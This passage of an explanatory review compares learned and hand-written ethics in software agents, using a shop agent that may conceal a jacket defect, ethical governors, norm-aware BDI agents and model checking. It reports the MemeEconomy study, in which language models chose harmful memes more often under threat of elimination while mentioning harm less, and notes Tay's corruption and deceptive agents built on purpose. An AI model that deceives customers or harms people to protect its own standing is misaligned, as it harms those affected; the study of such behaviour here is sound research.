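| Small, over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Small, product | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Small, reward that changes twice | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Medium, over-consumption | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Medium, reward that changes twice | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

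QSOM did best in most settings, though its lead over DDPG on over-consumption was statistically significant in only one of four. QDSOM scored below QSOM on both changing rewards in every setting, even though its maps were supposed to cope better with change.

The experiment provides much better evidence of learning than a single sale with made-up feedback. However, the score is the neighbourhood's average reward, so it measures how well the agents achieved what their designers rewarded, not whether people would consider the resulting distribution of electricity fair. The changes were also fairly mild, because the original consideration always remained part of the reward.

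### Judges that supply the reward

In an earlier system, described in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021), learning agents receive rewards based on the verdicts of separate judging agents. The judges follow Ethicaa, the BDI design by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier. Each judge has explicit moral values and rules, and decides whether a learner's action was moral, immoral or neutral. The system turns these verdicts into numbers and combines them into one reward. The learners use a reinforcement learning algorithm of the QDSOM type.

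Chaput and colleagues applied the system to electricity sharing, with four values: security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability. Some scenarios added or removed judges while the agents were learning. Chaput and colleagues report that the agents adapted to the judges' rules, including when the rules changed.

In the shop, one judge might approve of sales and another of honesty. Suppose a moral verdict counts as 1, an immoral one as 0, and the reward is the average. Concealment gets 0.5, because only the sales judge approves. Telling the truth gets 1 with the 40 per cent of customers who buy and 0.5 with the rest, an average of 0.7, so the agent learns honesty. But if the shop adds a second commercial judge that gives the same verdicts as the first, concealment rises to 0.67 and telling the truth falls to 0.6. With averaging, whether the agent learns honesty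 depends on how many judges favour sales and how many favour honesty. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that their way of resolving conflicts is simple, and suggest that the judges could argue or negotiate instead.

The system is a hybrid, since designers write the judges' rules and the learners find out how to satisfy them. It need not be consequentialist, because the honesty judge can condemn concealment even if it never rains. Keeping the rules separate lets people change one without rebuilding the learner. People can also read the rules, even though they cannot easily interpret what the learner has learned. But Chaput and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the learner will comply, and the judges may need extensive data about the learner. An honesty judge would need data on what the seller believed about the jacket, for example.

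Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), used symbolic judgements to guide reinforcement learning. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) published a journal version of the 2021 system. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a later framework, AJAR, with one judge for each moral value. AJAR combines the judges' rewards with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. Depending on how the designer combines them, enough income could in principle outweigh a bad verdict on honesty.

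Other researchers keep ethics out of the reward. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose an agent that learns moral reasons from a human judge. If the agent makes a sale by concealing that a product lacks a property the customer asked for, the judge might tell it that the customer's request is a reason to mention the missing property. The learned reasons then act as a shield that limits which actions the reward learner can choose, so a profitable sale cannot compensate for breaking an obligation. This approach is bottom-up but not consequentialist. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* tested an agent of this kind by checking whether it followed the judge's guidance in moral dilemmas. Total reward would have been misleading, since the agent is supposed to give up reward when morality requires it.

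### Learning inside the BDI cycle

The learners in the electricity experiments have no stored desires or intentions, but many researchers have added machine learning to BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini say that dozens of new frameworks appear every year. Their survey sorts this work by whether it concerns an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They also include programs that nobody calls BDI agents if those programs have corresponding parts. For example, if a program uses a text description of the world to choose its actions, they treat that description as a set of beliefs.

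None of the survey's six research questions mentions ethics, and neither do its search terms, which include "neural networks", "decision tree" and "language models". The survey therefore can't show what share of the work concerns ethics, and a search for moral terms might have found more of it. The research questions cover which component learns, how it learns and whether the software runs, but not whether the agent behaves any better.

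In the shop, learning could improve every part of the agent without making it more ethical:

| Part of the agent | What it could learn | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | To infer from a customer's remarks that he is going to the mountains | The agent knows the defect is dangerous but may still conceal it |
| Desires | Which goals usually lead to higher income | The agent tries to sell the customer boots as well |
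| Plans | New sequences of steps that lead to a sale | The agent finds a form of concealment that nobody wrote |
| Plan selection | Which plan succeeds most often | The agent picks concealment, which sells to everyone, over honesty, which sells to 40 per cent |

These lessons make the agent better at achieving whatever its designer counts as success. They count as ethical learning only if the measure of success includes the effects on the customer.

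Agiollo and Omicini also warn against what they call "eliminativism", following Ricci and colleagues: the growing tendency of programmers who build agents around powerful learning models to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary. Their objection concerns software engineering, but it also matters for ethics, because a separate belief store lets an investigator check whether the agent had stored the fact that the jacket was not waterproof when it sold it.

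### Language models with BDI headings

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent agents are built around one, and some structure its output under the headings "belief", "desire" and "intention". Developers may also train these models with rewards based on human feedback, so part of the models' ethics may be bottom-up before they are used in agents.

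A BDI architecture requires more than the headings. In a BDI agent, deleting the belief that a jacket is in stock stops the plan to sell it. In a language-model agent, the "belief" is text that can influence what the model writes next, but the model may reach the same decision without it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no equivalent of the operation that adds a fact to a traditional knowledge base. If the shopkeeper tells a model that the jacket is not waterproof, the model can use this fact for the rest of that conversation, but not in the next one unless the surrounding software saves the fact and supplies it again, or someone retrains the model.

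Programmers can put a language model inside a real BDI architecture. For example, the model could turn a customer's message into the belief that he wants a waterproof jacket, and an ordinary BDI program could then choose the plan. Agiollo and Omicini describe a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to use generative AI in this way at key steps of the reasoning cycle.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used BDI headings to study how language models justify harmful choices. The models play investors in internet memes who earn "karma", the votes their posts receive. In each round, a model reads about a real event, writes down its beliefs and desires, and chooses a meme and an online community to post it in. Some memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or present false claims about a public figure as fact. The instructions warn that such memes may be removed. In the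 high-pressure version, a model that misses its karma target drops out of the simulation.

The dataset has 300 events, of which the experiments used 98. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The harmful share rose from 39 to 61 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 79 to 90 per cent for Gemma3-12B, so it was already substantial without pressure. It did not rise steadily over the rounds, so the models were not gradually learning to choose harmful memes.

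A follow-up with three models and 1,089 decisions tested the kinds of pressure separately. Asking for more karma, raising the target or using threatening language had no clear effect. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised harmful choices by 9.2 points (confidence interval 1.0 to 17.3).

Sakib and colleagues also counted how often a model mentioned harm or risk in its belief section before choosing a harmful meme. Under pressure, this fell from 100 per cent to 43 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 100 per cent to 46 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. When asked directly about 92 memes outside the game, the models classed 88 per cent as harmful. Under pressure in the game, they mentioned harm or risk for only 53 per cent of the same memes. Part of this gap may arise because the models were asked directly about harm only outside the game.

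The measure is crude. It searches for about 30 words and fragments, including "risk", "removed" and "ban", so a model that mentions only losing its post counts as acknowledging harm. The fragment "ban" also matches "urban". Its agreement with a panel of language-model judges was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Sakib and colleagues warn that the written beliefs and desires are "behavioral probes rather than ground-truth cognition", because language models often justify a choice after the fact. To check whether the headings caused the effect, they removed the headings for two models. The rise in harmful choices under pressure shrank from 21.7 to 15.6 points for GPT-5.1 and stayed almost the same for Gemini 3 Flash (18.7 and 18.8). A BDI program needs its beliefs and intentions to choose plans in its usual way, whereas these models behaved much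 the same without the headings.

The distinction matters for how one explains the harmful choices. Sakib and colleagues say that pressure changes what a model wants and not what it sees. But harmful memes were a bad investment. A post with base value b in the right community earns 6b, while a harmful one has a 30 per cent chance of removal and a penalty of 4b:

expected karma = 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

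For the same base value, a harmless humorous meme would earn twice as much karma. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models overestimate how much karma edgy content earns. In BDI terms, that is a false belief, so the models' desires might stay the same under pressure while they act on this mistake. A programmer could check this in a real BDI agent by inspecting its stored payoffs, but the text under a heading is not enough to tell.

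The models also showed no sign of learning from bad outcomes, which a bottom-up ethical agent needs to do. In a tournament between all ten, they chose harmful memes in 63 per cent of rounds after a post was removed and in 35 per cent of other rounds. The models that chose harmful memes most often also lost the most posts, so this difference does not show that removals made them worse. Any learning would have been from their own losses, because the karma score does not account for the people whom a meme insults.

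The team also used the records of these choices to train a small model, MemeAgent, to approve or block each decision. It was right 97.5 per cent of the time, against 73.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 without this training. But MemeAgent's input included the label that marks a meme as harmful, and the correct answer was to block exactly the memes with that label. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether a model can learn to recognise harm from an agent's stated beliefs and desires. Sakib and colleagues leave a test without the label for future work.

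## Writing the ethics in advance: rules and ethical governors in BDI agents

MemeAgent learned from labelled examples which decisions to block. A designer can instead write the criteria for blocking decisions into the agent before it starts work. In BDI agents this often means adding an ethical governor, a separate component that checks or ranks the agent's proposed actions on ethical grounds before the agent carries them out. An early example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons, which checked proposed targets against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and rejected any they prohibited.

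### The shop agent under a rule

The shop's programmers might forbid the agent to conceal a relevant difference between what a customer asked for and what it offers him. A program cannot apply the word "relevant" as it stands, so they count a difference as relevant if the customer asked for a property and the item lacks it. In Jason, the rule could look like this:

```
forbidden(offer(Item, Customer))
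    :- wants(Customer, Property)
       & not has(Item, Property)
       & not told(Customer, Item, Property).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The governor forbids offering an item if the customer wants some property, the agent has no belief that the item has it, and the agent has not told the customer that the item lacks it.

When the customer asks for a light, blue, waterproof jacket, the agent selects the concealing plan as before, because it has the highest score. It praises the jacket's colour and weight, but the governor blocks the next step, the offer, because all three conditions hold. The agent falls back on the honest plan and tells the customer that the jacket is not waterproof, after which it may offer the jacket. The shop may well lose the sale, but the agent behaves honestly without any customer having to get wet first.

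The next customer wants "something light and blue for a week in the mountains". He doesn't mention rain because he assumes any mountain jacket keeps it out. The windproof jacket has every property he asked for, so the governor forbids nothing and the agent sells it to him without a warning. The rule also fails when the supplier has mislabelled a jacket as waterproof, because the agent then believes the jacket is waterproof.

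The programmers could extend the rule to cover the mountains by using the method in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021). The method pairs a condition, called a guard, with a change to the agent's ethical settings that applies while the condition holds. In the paper's smart home example, the ability to see is normally worth 10 units of utility, but nothing at night, when people are asleep. In the shop, the guard could be that the customer is going to the mountains, and the change could add waterproofing to the properties he is presumed to want. The programmers would have to write separate guards for sailing, fishing and every other trip that calls for a waterproof jacket.

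### When every plan breaks a rule

A veto helps only if it leaves the agent an acceptable plan. For example, a shop's agent may have promised the only waterproof jacket to somebody else when a storm begins and a customer is about to walk home over the hills. If the agent sells him the jacket, it breaks the promise. If it refuses, he is in danger, and if it sells him the windproof jacket without a warning, it also deceives him. A governor that vetoed every violation would leave the agent no plan to carry out.

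In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster describe an agent called ETHAN that ranks plans by the ethical concerns they violate. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues explain that the design treats normal operation as ethical by default. When something unexpected happens, a planning or learning program generates new options, and the agent chooses between them using several ethical principles whose order of priority depends on the context.

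A simple ordering of this kind compares plans on the most serious concern first and moves to the next concern only if they tie. With danger ranked above deception, and deception above broken promises, the storm looks like this:

| Plan | Endangers the customer | Deceives him | Breaks a promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the promised jacket | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Refuse to sell | Yes | No | No | 2 |
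| Sell the windproof jacket without a warning | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |

On a dry day, refusing would violate nothing and would rank first. Under this ordering, no number of broken promises can outweigh one endangered customer. This avoids the trade-offs of a utilitarian sum but may be too strict when the danger is slight. ETHAN relies on an outside agent to supply the ranking, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 work does not explain how this would happen.

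### Judging what is good and what is right

Another design uses a theory of the good to evaluate whether an action is moral and a theory of the right to decide whether to do it. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) illustrate the difference with a starving orphan who steals an apple. Stealing is immoral by ordinary moral rules, but some philosophers think it is acceptable in this case.

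Their ethical judgement process has four parts:

1. The awareness process turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
2. The evaluation process works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are feasible.
3. The goodness process identifies the moral actions. It uses "value supports", which link an action in a given situation to a value such as generosity, and moral rules, which attach verdicts such as "immoral" to actions or values.
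4. The rightness process tests the actions against several ethical principles and selects one according to the agent's order of preference among those principles.

The moral rules can be about consequences, duties or virtues, so the process does not commit the designer to one ethical theory. Honesty, for example, has two supports: not telling people anything that conflicts with the agent's own beliefs, and telling people what the agent believes when they believe something else. The second rules out lying by omission, so it would protect the customer bound for the mountains, provided the agent had worked out that he wrongly believes the jacket is waterproof.

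Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, built the process into BDI agents that trade shares. Their agents have three principles. The most preferred permits an action that is feasible, desired and moral. The second permits one that is feasible, desired and not immoral, and the third permits one that is feasible, moral and not undesired. None of them permits an action that any moral rule condemns. In the shop, with honesty as the only value and income as the only desire, the principles would give these results:

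| Action | Desired | Moral verdict | Best principle it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal the defect and offer the jacket | Yes | Immoral | None |
| Admit the defect and offer the jacket | Yes | Moral | First |
| Offer him gloves instead | Yes | Neutral | Second |
| Tell him that the shop next door has waterproof jackets | Neither way | Moral | Third |

The agent admits the defect. But if the windproof jacket has sold out, it will try to sell the customer gloves before it sends him next door, because the second principle comes before the third. A designer who wanted a more helpful agent would have to reverse those two principles.

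In the simulated market, ten agents per share placed random orders to create activity. Eight others traded for profit by following price trends, and two ethical agents used the same strategy to determine what they desired. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500. The ethical agents' rules favoured the electrical manufacturer Legrand because it carried an environmental label. Trading the French energy company EDF was both moral and immoral, since nuclear power conflicts with promoting renewable energy but helps to limit climate change.

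Cointe and colleagues show the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they consider representative. It traded Legrand most often and other shares when no moral trade was available. Its EDF holding never changed, because no principle permits an action with an immoral side. The ban covered selling as well as buying, so an agent that started with EDF shares had to keep them, which an investor opposed to nuclear power would probably not want. The simulation shows that a few rules can steer a BDI trader, but Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much profit the rules cost or how ethical traders affect a market.

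An agent can also use the process to judge other agents, with or without information about them. In a small demonstration, an agent named Robin Hood learns that Little John has given money to Peter. Robin Hood does not believe that Peter is poor, so he judges the gift unethical. When he judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs, which include that Peter is poor, he finds it ethical.

### Choosing among simulated outcomes

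Stored rules are of limited use to a robot that has to predict whether somebody is about to walk into danger. Bremner, Winfield and colleagues therefore combined a BDI program with a simulator like the one in Winfield's consequence engine. The new robot keeps its measurements separate and compares them in a fixed order, whereas the earlier one merged its predictions into a single score. The team used Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a test code of ethics because they are simple and well known, not because it thought them adequate.

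The program first compares how far from danger each option would leave the human. If the options tie, it compares how close each would bring the robot to a place the human has ordered it to go, and then how far from danger each would leave the robot. Two further rules, including a preference for reaching the human's path early, break any remaining ties.

Each measurement has a threshold, which for distance from danger was 1.5 metres in most of the tests. If one option leaves the human 1 metre from danger and another leaves him 2 metres away, the robot prefers the second. Distances of 2 and 3 metres are both above the threshold, so the robot treats them as equally good. The thresholds are therefore part of the ethics. For example, a high threshold for the robot's own safety makes it more inclined to protect itself.

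A governor that can only veto options cannot make the robot rescue anyone, because the robot's ordinary controller isn't designed to propose rescues. If both of the controller's options would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each a point where the robot could step into his path. The program then compares all five options.

The team tested the design with two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing one "dangerous" object and one safe one. One robot played the human and walked at 2 centimetres a second, half the speed of the other.

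| Test | Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object |
| Obedience | The "human" ordered it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | The "human" walked towards danger | Intercepted him, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue against orders | The "human" ordered it to the dangerous object and walked there himself | Intercepted him, then obeyed |
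| Rescue with tie-breaking rules | As in the rescue test | Intercepted him nearer the danger, but squarely on his path |

Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each test, which they call representative of several, so there is no success rate to compare with the earlier robot's. They also did not test their robot with two people in danger at once, which had made the earlier robot dither. Their design adds an "ethical black box", which records the agent's beliefs, the rule it used and the comparisons it made.

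### A consequentialist agent with nothing to learn

A designer can also write utilitarian scores in advance. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) presents a general framework for this in Jason. The framework leaves the BDI reasoning cycle unchanged and divides the governor among several agents. An execution agent asks for advice. Evidential reasoners, each responsible for one concern such as safety or privacy, suggest actions. An arbiter chooses one, and the execution agent carries it out.

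In the utilitarian case study, a robot accompanies a human around a simulated site with patches of radiation. A safety reasoner suggests keeping the robot close enough to warn him, while an autonomy reasoner suggests keeping it away, especially when he is annoyed. He counts as annoyed once the robot has been next to him for at least four consecutive steps. The arbiter multiplies the utility of each suggestion by the weight of the reasoner that made it. When the human is near high radiation and the robot is too far away, moving towards him has a utility of 3. A safety weight of 1.2 raises this to 3.6, which is more than the 3 for staying away from an annoyed human. If the designer raised the autonomy weight to 1.3, staying away would win with 3.9.

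The experimenters ran 200 steps with each set of weights. The human entered radiation more often when autonomy had more weight. Giving safety more weight annoyed him more without reducing his exposure, because warnings already had high utilities and the extra weight did not produce more warnings.

The other case study uses a simple form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. A smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and four reasoners each propose one action, labelled "yes", "maybe" or "no". The arbiter forwards every action labelled "yes". If there are none, it chooses the "maybe" action from the highest-priority reasoner. In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner's action was labelled "yes", so the home warned the teenager and did not tell the parents or the authorities.

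An agent built with this framework can be both consequentialist and wholly top-down, as Winfield's robot was. In the shop example, a programmer could give a customer-welfare reasoner the earlier forecasts, in which telling the truth scores higher than concealing the defect as long as customers who leave can buy a jacket next door. The agent would then be honest with its first customer for consequentialist reasons, without having learned anything. If the programmer had left the shop next door out of the forecasts, the agent would conceal the defect from every customer, even after complaints.

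Designers can also combine theories by hand. Dennis and colleagues gave a smart-home agent a reasoner based on Kant's principle of never using anyone merely as a means. This reasoner lets the agent switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps the children's presents, since the children benefit from the wrapping, but not when the parent only wants to watch television. The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, so a utilitarian reasoner chooses among those that remain. On its own, the utilitarian reasoner would switch on the console in both cases.

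In a recent Brazilian bachelor's thesis, *Implementação de agentes éticos na resolução de conflitos envolvendo veículos autônomos*, Yamazaki (2026) used three BDI agents to handle conflicts at a road junction. One drives the vehicle, one acts as the governor, and one stands in for a human supervisor. The governor assigns utilities to braking, swerving and carrying on, based on Germany's ethics code for automated driving. If a pedestrian is crossing, for example, braking gets 10 and carrying on gets −1. The driving agent can question advice that conflicts with what it perceives.

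The governor decides alone only if the best action leads the second best by a sufficient margin, which is larger in school zones. If a pedestrian is in front and another vehicle is close behind, the governor hands the decision to the supervisor, because braking risks a collision with the vehicle and continuing risks hitting the pedestrian. Yamazaki reports that across six scenarios the system correctly distinguished the conflicts it could resolve from those it had to hand over, judged by the utilities and margins he had chosen. His design excludes emergencies that leave too little time for the agents to exchange messages, and a real human supervisor would need even more time.

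### Norms that an agent may break

Some researchers want agents to be able to break rules knowingly. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026) mention people who went out during a COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families. A norm-aware agent should be able to comply with a norm by adding steps to its plan, violate it after considering the consequences, or choose a different plan because of the norm.

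The main example is a traveller who must have a valid ticket on public transport or pay a fine. The programmer turns this norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. The programmer then attaches the norm to the traveller's plan for taking the train and describes each option by features such as speed and cost. The agent chooses an option based on its preferences over these features.

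In one setting, a ticket costs 1 and the expected fine, adjusted for the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. An agent that values contributing to public services counts only half the ticket price, so it compares 0.5 with 1.5 and buys a ticket. An agent that resents such spending counts the price double, so it compares 2 with 1.5 and travels without a ticket. If driving is cheap enough, the agent drives instead. The method works in Jason without changes to the platform. Winikoff and colleagues have so far demonstrated it only on small examples like this one.

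In the shop, a norm might require sellers to disclose missing properties or pay a penalty. On the earlier figures, concealment brings 30 more in expected profit than telling the truth, so an agent that cared only about money would break the norm if it expected a penalty of 25 and comply if it expected 35. This flexibility makes sense for train fares, but a designer who considers deception wrong regardless of the money involved would prefer a veto.

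The method does not easily handle norms that forbid a state of affairs, because BDI platforms do not normally check in advance whether a plan will bring that state about. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state. For example, "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". The shop's rule also forbids an action in place of a state. The programmers presumably want to prevent a customer from leaving with a false belief about his jacket, but the rule they wrote forbids making an offer before a disclosure. The customer bound for the mountains formed his false belief in another way, so the rule did not help him.

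### What a proof covers

When the ethics is in a separate component, programmers can try to prove that the component follows its rules. They usually use model checking, in which a program runs the agent's decision-making on every combination of the inputs in its model and checks whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, a situation in which the agent violates the property.

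For one property of one jacket, the shop's rule depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer wants the property, whether the agent believes the jacket has it, and whether the agent has told him it is missing. These give eight combinations, and the checker confirms that the agent makes no offer in the one the rule forbids. If the programmer had left `Item` out of `told`, a check with two jackets would have found a counterexample in which the agent warns the customer about the first jacket and then sells him the second without a warning. Ten properties would give more than a billion combinations, so checking can quickly become impractical.

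Bremner and colleagues ran into this problem with their robot. They wanted to prove three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. The first is roughly that the robot never selects an option if another would leave the human in significantly less danger. With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three options, they stopped the checker after a week without a result. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if option 1 is better than option 2 and option 2 better than option 3, option 1 is also better than option 3. This reduced the model to about 1.7 million states, and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours.

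Without the assumption, the checker also found cases in which the preferences formed a cycle and the program selected nothing. The team argues informally that real distances cannot produce such a cycle, and suggests monitoring the assumptions while the robot runs. They consider a proof for three options enough because the planner adds three, although the program compared five in the rescue tests. The result probably extends to five, since the program compares options in pairs, but the proof does not establish this.

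Other proofs are similarly narrow. Dennis and colleagues proved that their utilitarian and Kantian agents will both evacuate the house if they believe there is a fire. ETHAN's developers also used model checking, but on a system that Bremner and colleagues describe as entirely hypothetical.

A proof also depends on how accurately it models the program and the world. An earlier team modelled Winfield's robot on a five-by-five grid and obtained very different probabilities from those in the experiments. To reduce such errors, Bremner and colleagues generated their model automatically from the robot's code, but the checker still examined a translation of that code. They say nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, only that it acts for the right reasons given what it believes. For example, the shop agent could pass every check and still sell a leaking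 jacket if the jacket's label was false.

A proof also doesn't show that the rules are morally sound. The sale to the customer bound for the mountains would pass model checking, because the agent followed its rule exactly. Dennis and colleagues list questions that their method leaves open, including whose values the designers consult, whom they leave out, and what happens if the rules fail to capture those values. They add that someone could use the same techniques to build an unethical agent. For example, a dishonest shopkeeper could use a model checker to prove that his agent never mentions a defect.

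## How learned ethics compares with ethics written in advance

The same shopkeeper could train a learning agent to hide defects by rewarding it whenever a customer fails to notice one. So learning does not in itself make an agent's ethics better than rules do. The two approaches are also harder to tell apart than their names suggest.

### What "bottom-up" covers

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify case-based reasoning as top-down and Zhong and colleagues classify it as bottom-up, although both were considering the same two programs, Truth-Teller and McLaren's SIROCCO. Truth-Teller compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO finds the past cases and sections of the engineers' code that bear on a new problem. People supplied the cases for both. The programs are top-down if "top-down" means that people provide the moral knowledge, and bottom-up if "bottom-up" means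 that the reasoning starts from examples, although Zhong and colleagues themselves call the method "non-learning". Unlike these programs, the Casuist BDI-agent makes its own cases, by acting and then asking the customer.

Zhong and colleagues also list methods that calculate utilities, such as JEREMY and Winfield's robot, as top-down. The Casuist agent calculates a utilitarian score and reasons from cases, so it fits both of their categories. They admit that the labels are partly subjective. For example, they class Guarini's neural network for judging killings as bottom-up, while Tolmeijer and colleagues class it as hybrid. The neural-network agent by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee appears twice in Zhong and colleagues' table, once as top-down and once as hybrid. Tolmeijer and colleagues sent their classifications to 45 researchers whose systems they had surveyed. Of the 18 who replied, 12 proposed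 changes, most of them minor.

It is more useful to ask where each part of the agent comes from:

| Part of the Casuist BDI-agent | Source |
|---|---|
| What counts as good (pleasure minus displeasure) | Designers |
| Whose pleasure counts | Designers |
| How high a score makes an act "ethical" | Designers |
| What makes two sales similar | Designers |
| How a particular sale turned out | The customer's feedback |
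| The verdict on that sale | The designers' formula, applied to the feedback |

The agent learns its verdicts on cases, but its designers write its standard of value in advance. It can still fairly be called bottom-up, since nobody told it that concealment was wrong. But it could not learn from any number of customers that honesty matters apart from how people feel. The agents that learned to share electricity had the same limit, because their designers wrote the rewards. An agent that also learned its standard would need a source for it, most obviously people's conduct and opinions.

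### What the surveys counted

The main table in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues has 50 entries for 49 papers, because one paper describes two machines. Of these entries, 30 are top-down, 7 are bottom-up and 13 are hybrid, although the survey's appendix lists one of the hybrids, a medical system, as top-down. These counts may understate the amount of learning, because the survey left out simulations in which ethics only emerges among agents and was published in 2020, before most of the work on language models.

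Of the machines Tolmeijer and colleagues classified, nine are purely consequentialist, and only two of those are bottom-up. One is Stuart Armstrong's method for letting an agent take on new values without interference from its old ones, and the other is a reinforcement learner by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman. Neither is a BDI agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues class Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's neural-network agent as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods that mixes consequentialism with particularism. They cite the Casuist BDI-agent without classifying it, probably because they chose one paper per author where several described similar systems. They found no purely consequentialist hybrid. The Casuist agent comes close to being one, if one treats its cases as a store of utilitarian verdicts and not as a form of particularism.

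Among the papers with more than an informal evaluation, about half tested the machine's output and half offered a formal proof. A test needs correct answers to compare the output with, and researchers took these from ordinary people, experts or laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out problems with all three. Most people once accepted slavery, experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions, and the law permits most lies. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee tested their neural-network agent against non-experts' answers. The table records tests for two of the seven bottom-up machines, also against non-experts' answers.

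Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one. This is weaker evidence for learning than it seems, because researchers usually evaluate a bottom-up system by how well it matches human judgements, which they already have from training. They evaluate a top-down system by whether it follows its own principles. A consequentialist would instead want to know what happened to the people the machine dealt with. For the shop agent, that means counting the customers who got soaked, regardless of whether the public approves of concealment or the rules allow it.

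### Two agents in the same shop

Suppose one shop uses the agent with the written disclosure rule, which requires the agent to mention any requested property that an item lacks. Another shop uses the best version of the Casuist agent, which becomes honest about jackets after the first complaint.

| | Written rule | Learning from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situations | Covers new items but misses new kinds of harm | Can learn of new kinds of harm, but only applies the lesson to similar sales |
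| Harm while learning | No learning, so gaps last until somebody edits the rule | Early customers suffer |
| Predictability | The same in every shop | Depends on which customers came, and in what order |
| Explanation | Cites the rule | Cites an earlier complaint |
| False or biased feedback | No effect | Can change the agent's behaviour |
| Work for the designers | Writing the rule and its exceptions | Choosing the features, the scale and the measure of similarity |
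| Who chooses the values | Designers | Designers, with ratings from customers |

Zhong and colleagues consider flexibility in new situations the main strength of bottom-up methods. The shop example only partly supports this. The rule has variables for the item and the property, so even on the first day it protects a customer who asks for a rope that is safe for climbing. The Casuist agent, which had learned only about jackets, did not recognise the rope as a similar case. But the rule missed the customer who was going to the mountains and never mentioned rain. A learning agent could record his complaint and warn the next such customer.

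A neural network will give an answer in any situation, though the answer may be poor. Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues built in 2021 to answer moral questions about everyday life, agreed closely with human judgements in its tests. But Zhong and colleagues report that members of the public who tried it complained of inconsistent and offensive answers, and found that they could change a verdict by rewording the question.

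The learning agent does its harm early, while harm from the written rule builds up slowly. In the earlier example, the learning agent concealed the defect from about 35 customers before the first complaint arrived. Suppose that it then makes no more mistakes, and that the agent with the rule sells one unsuitable jacket a week to someone going to the mountains. If customers in both shops are equally likely to get wet, the agent with the rule takes about 35 weeks to do as much harm. In practice, a programmer would probably correct the rule after a few complaints. The programmer would then be the one learning from experience, and could also infer from one soaked hiker that sailors need waterproof jackets too.

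The two agents also differ in predictability. The shop with the rule could open a second branch and expect the same conduct there, but two copies of the learning agent might behave differently after a month because one happened to have dry weather. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, consider some of this variation desirable because an agent should be able to adopt the morals of the society around it. They think that hard-coded values make an agent less adaptable and may carry over the developer's biases.

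How well an agent can explain itself depends less on whether it learned its ethics than on how it stores them. The Casuist agent can point to a complaint, which is arguably a better explanation than "my designers forbade it" because the complaint mentions the harm. A neural network trained on the same complaints could not do this. Zhong and colleagues cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that decision trees are much easier to inspect than neural networks, although both are learning methods.

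Learning agents are more exposed to bad feedback than agents whose rules are written in advance. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A rival shop could similarly corrupt the Casuist agent by sending it buyers who claim to be miserable after every honest sale. These false reports could not change a written rule, though a prejudiced designer could write the prejudice into the rule, where it would affect every customer.

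Both approaches may take more work than their supporters hope. Designers must amend a strict rule for every exception, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that such a rule can become extremely long. A learning system needs consistent labels and a machine-readable description of each situation. If the designers leave the customer's destination out of that description, the Casuist agent cannot learn anything about mountains from hikers' complaints.

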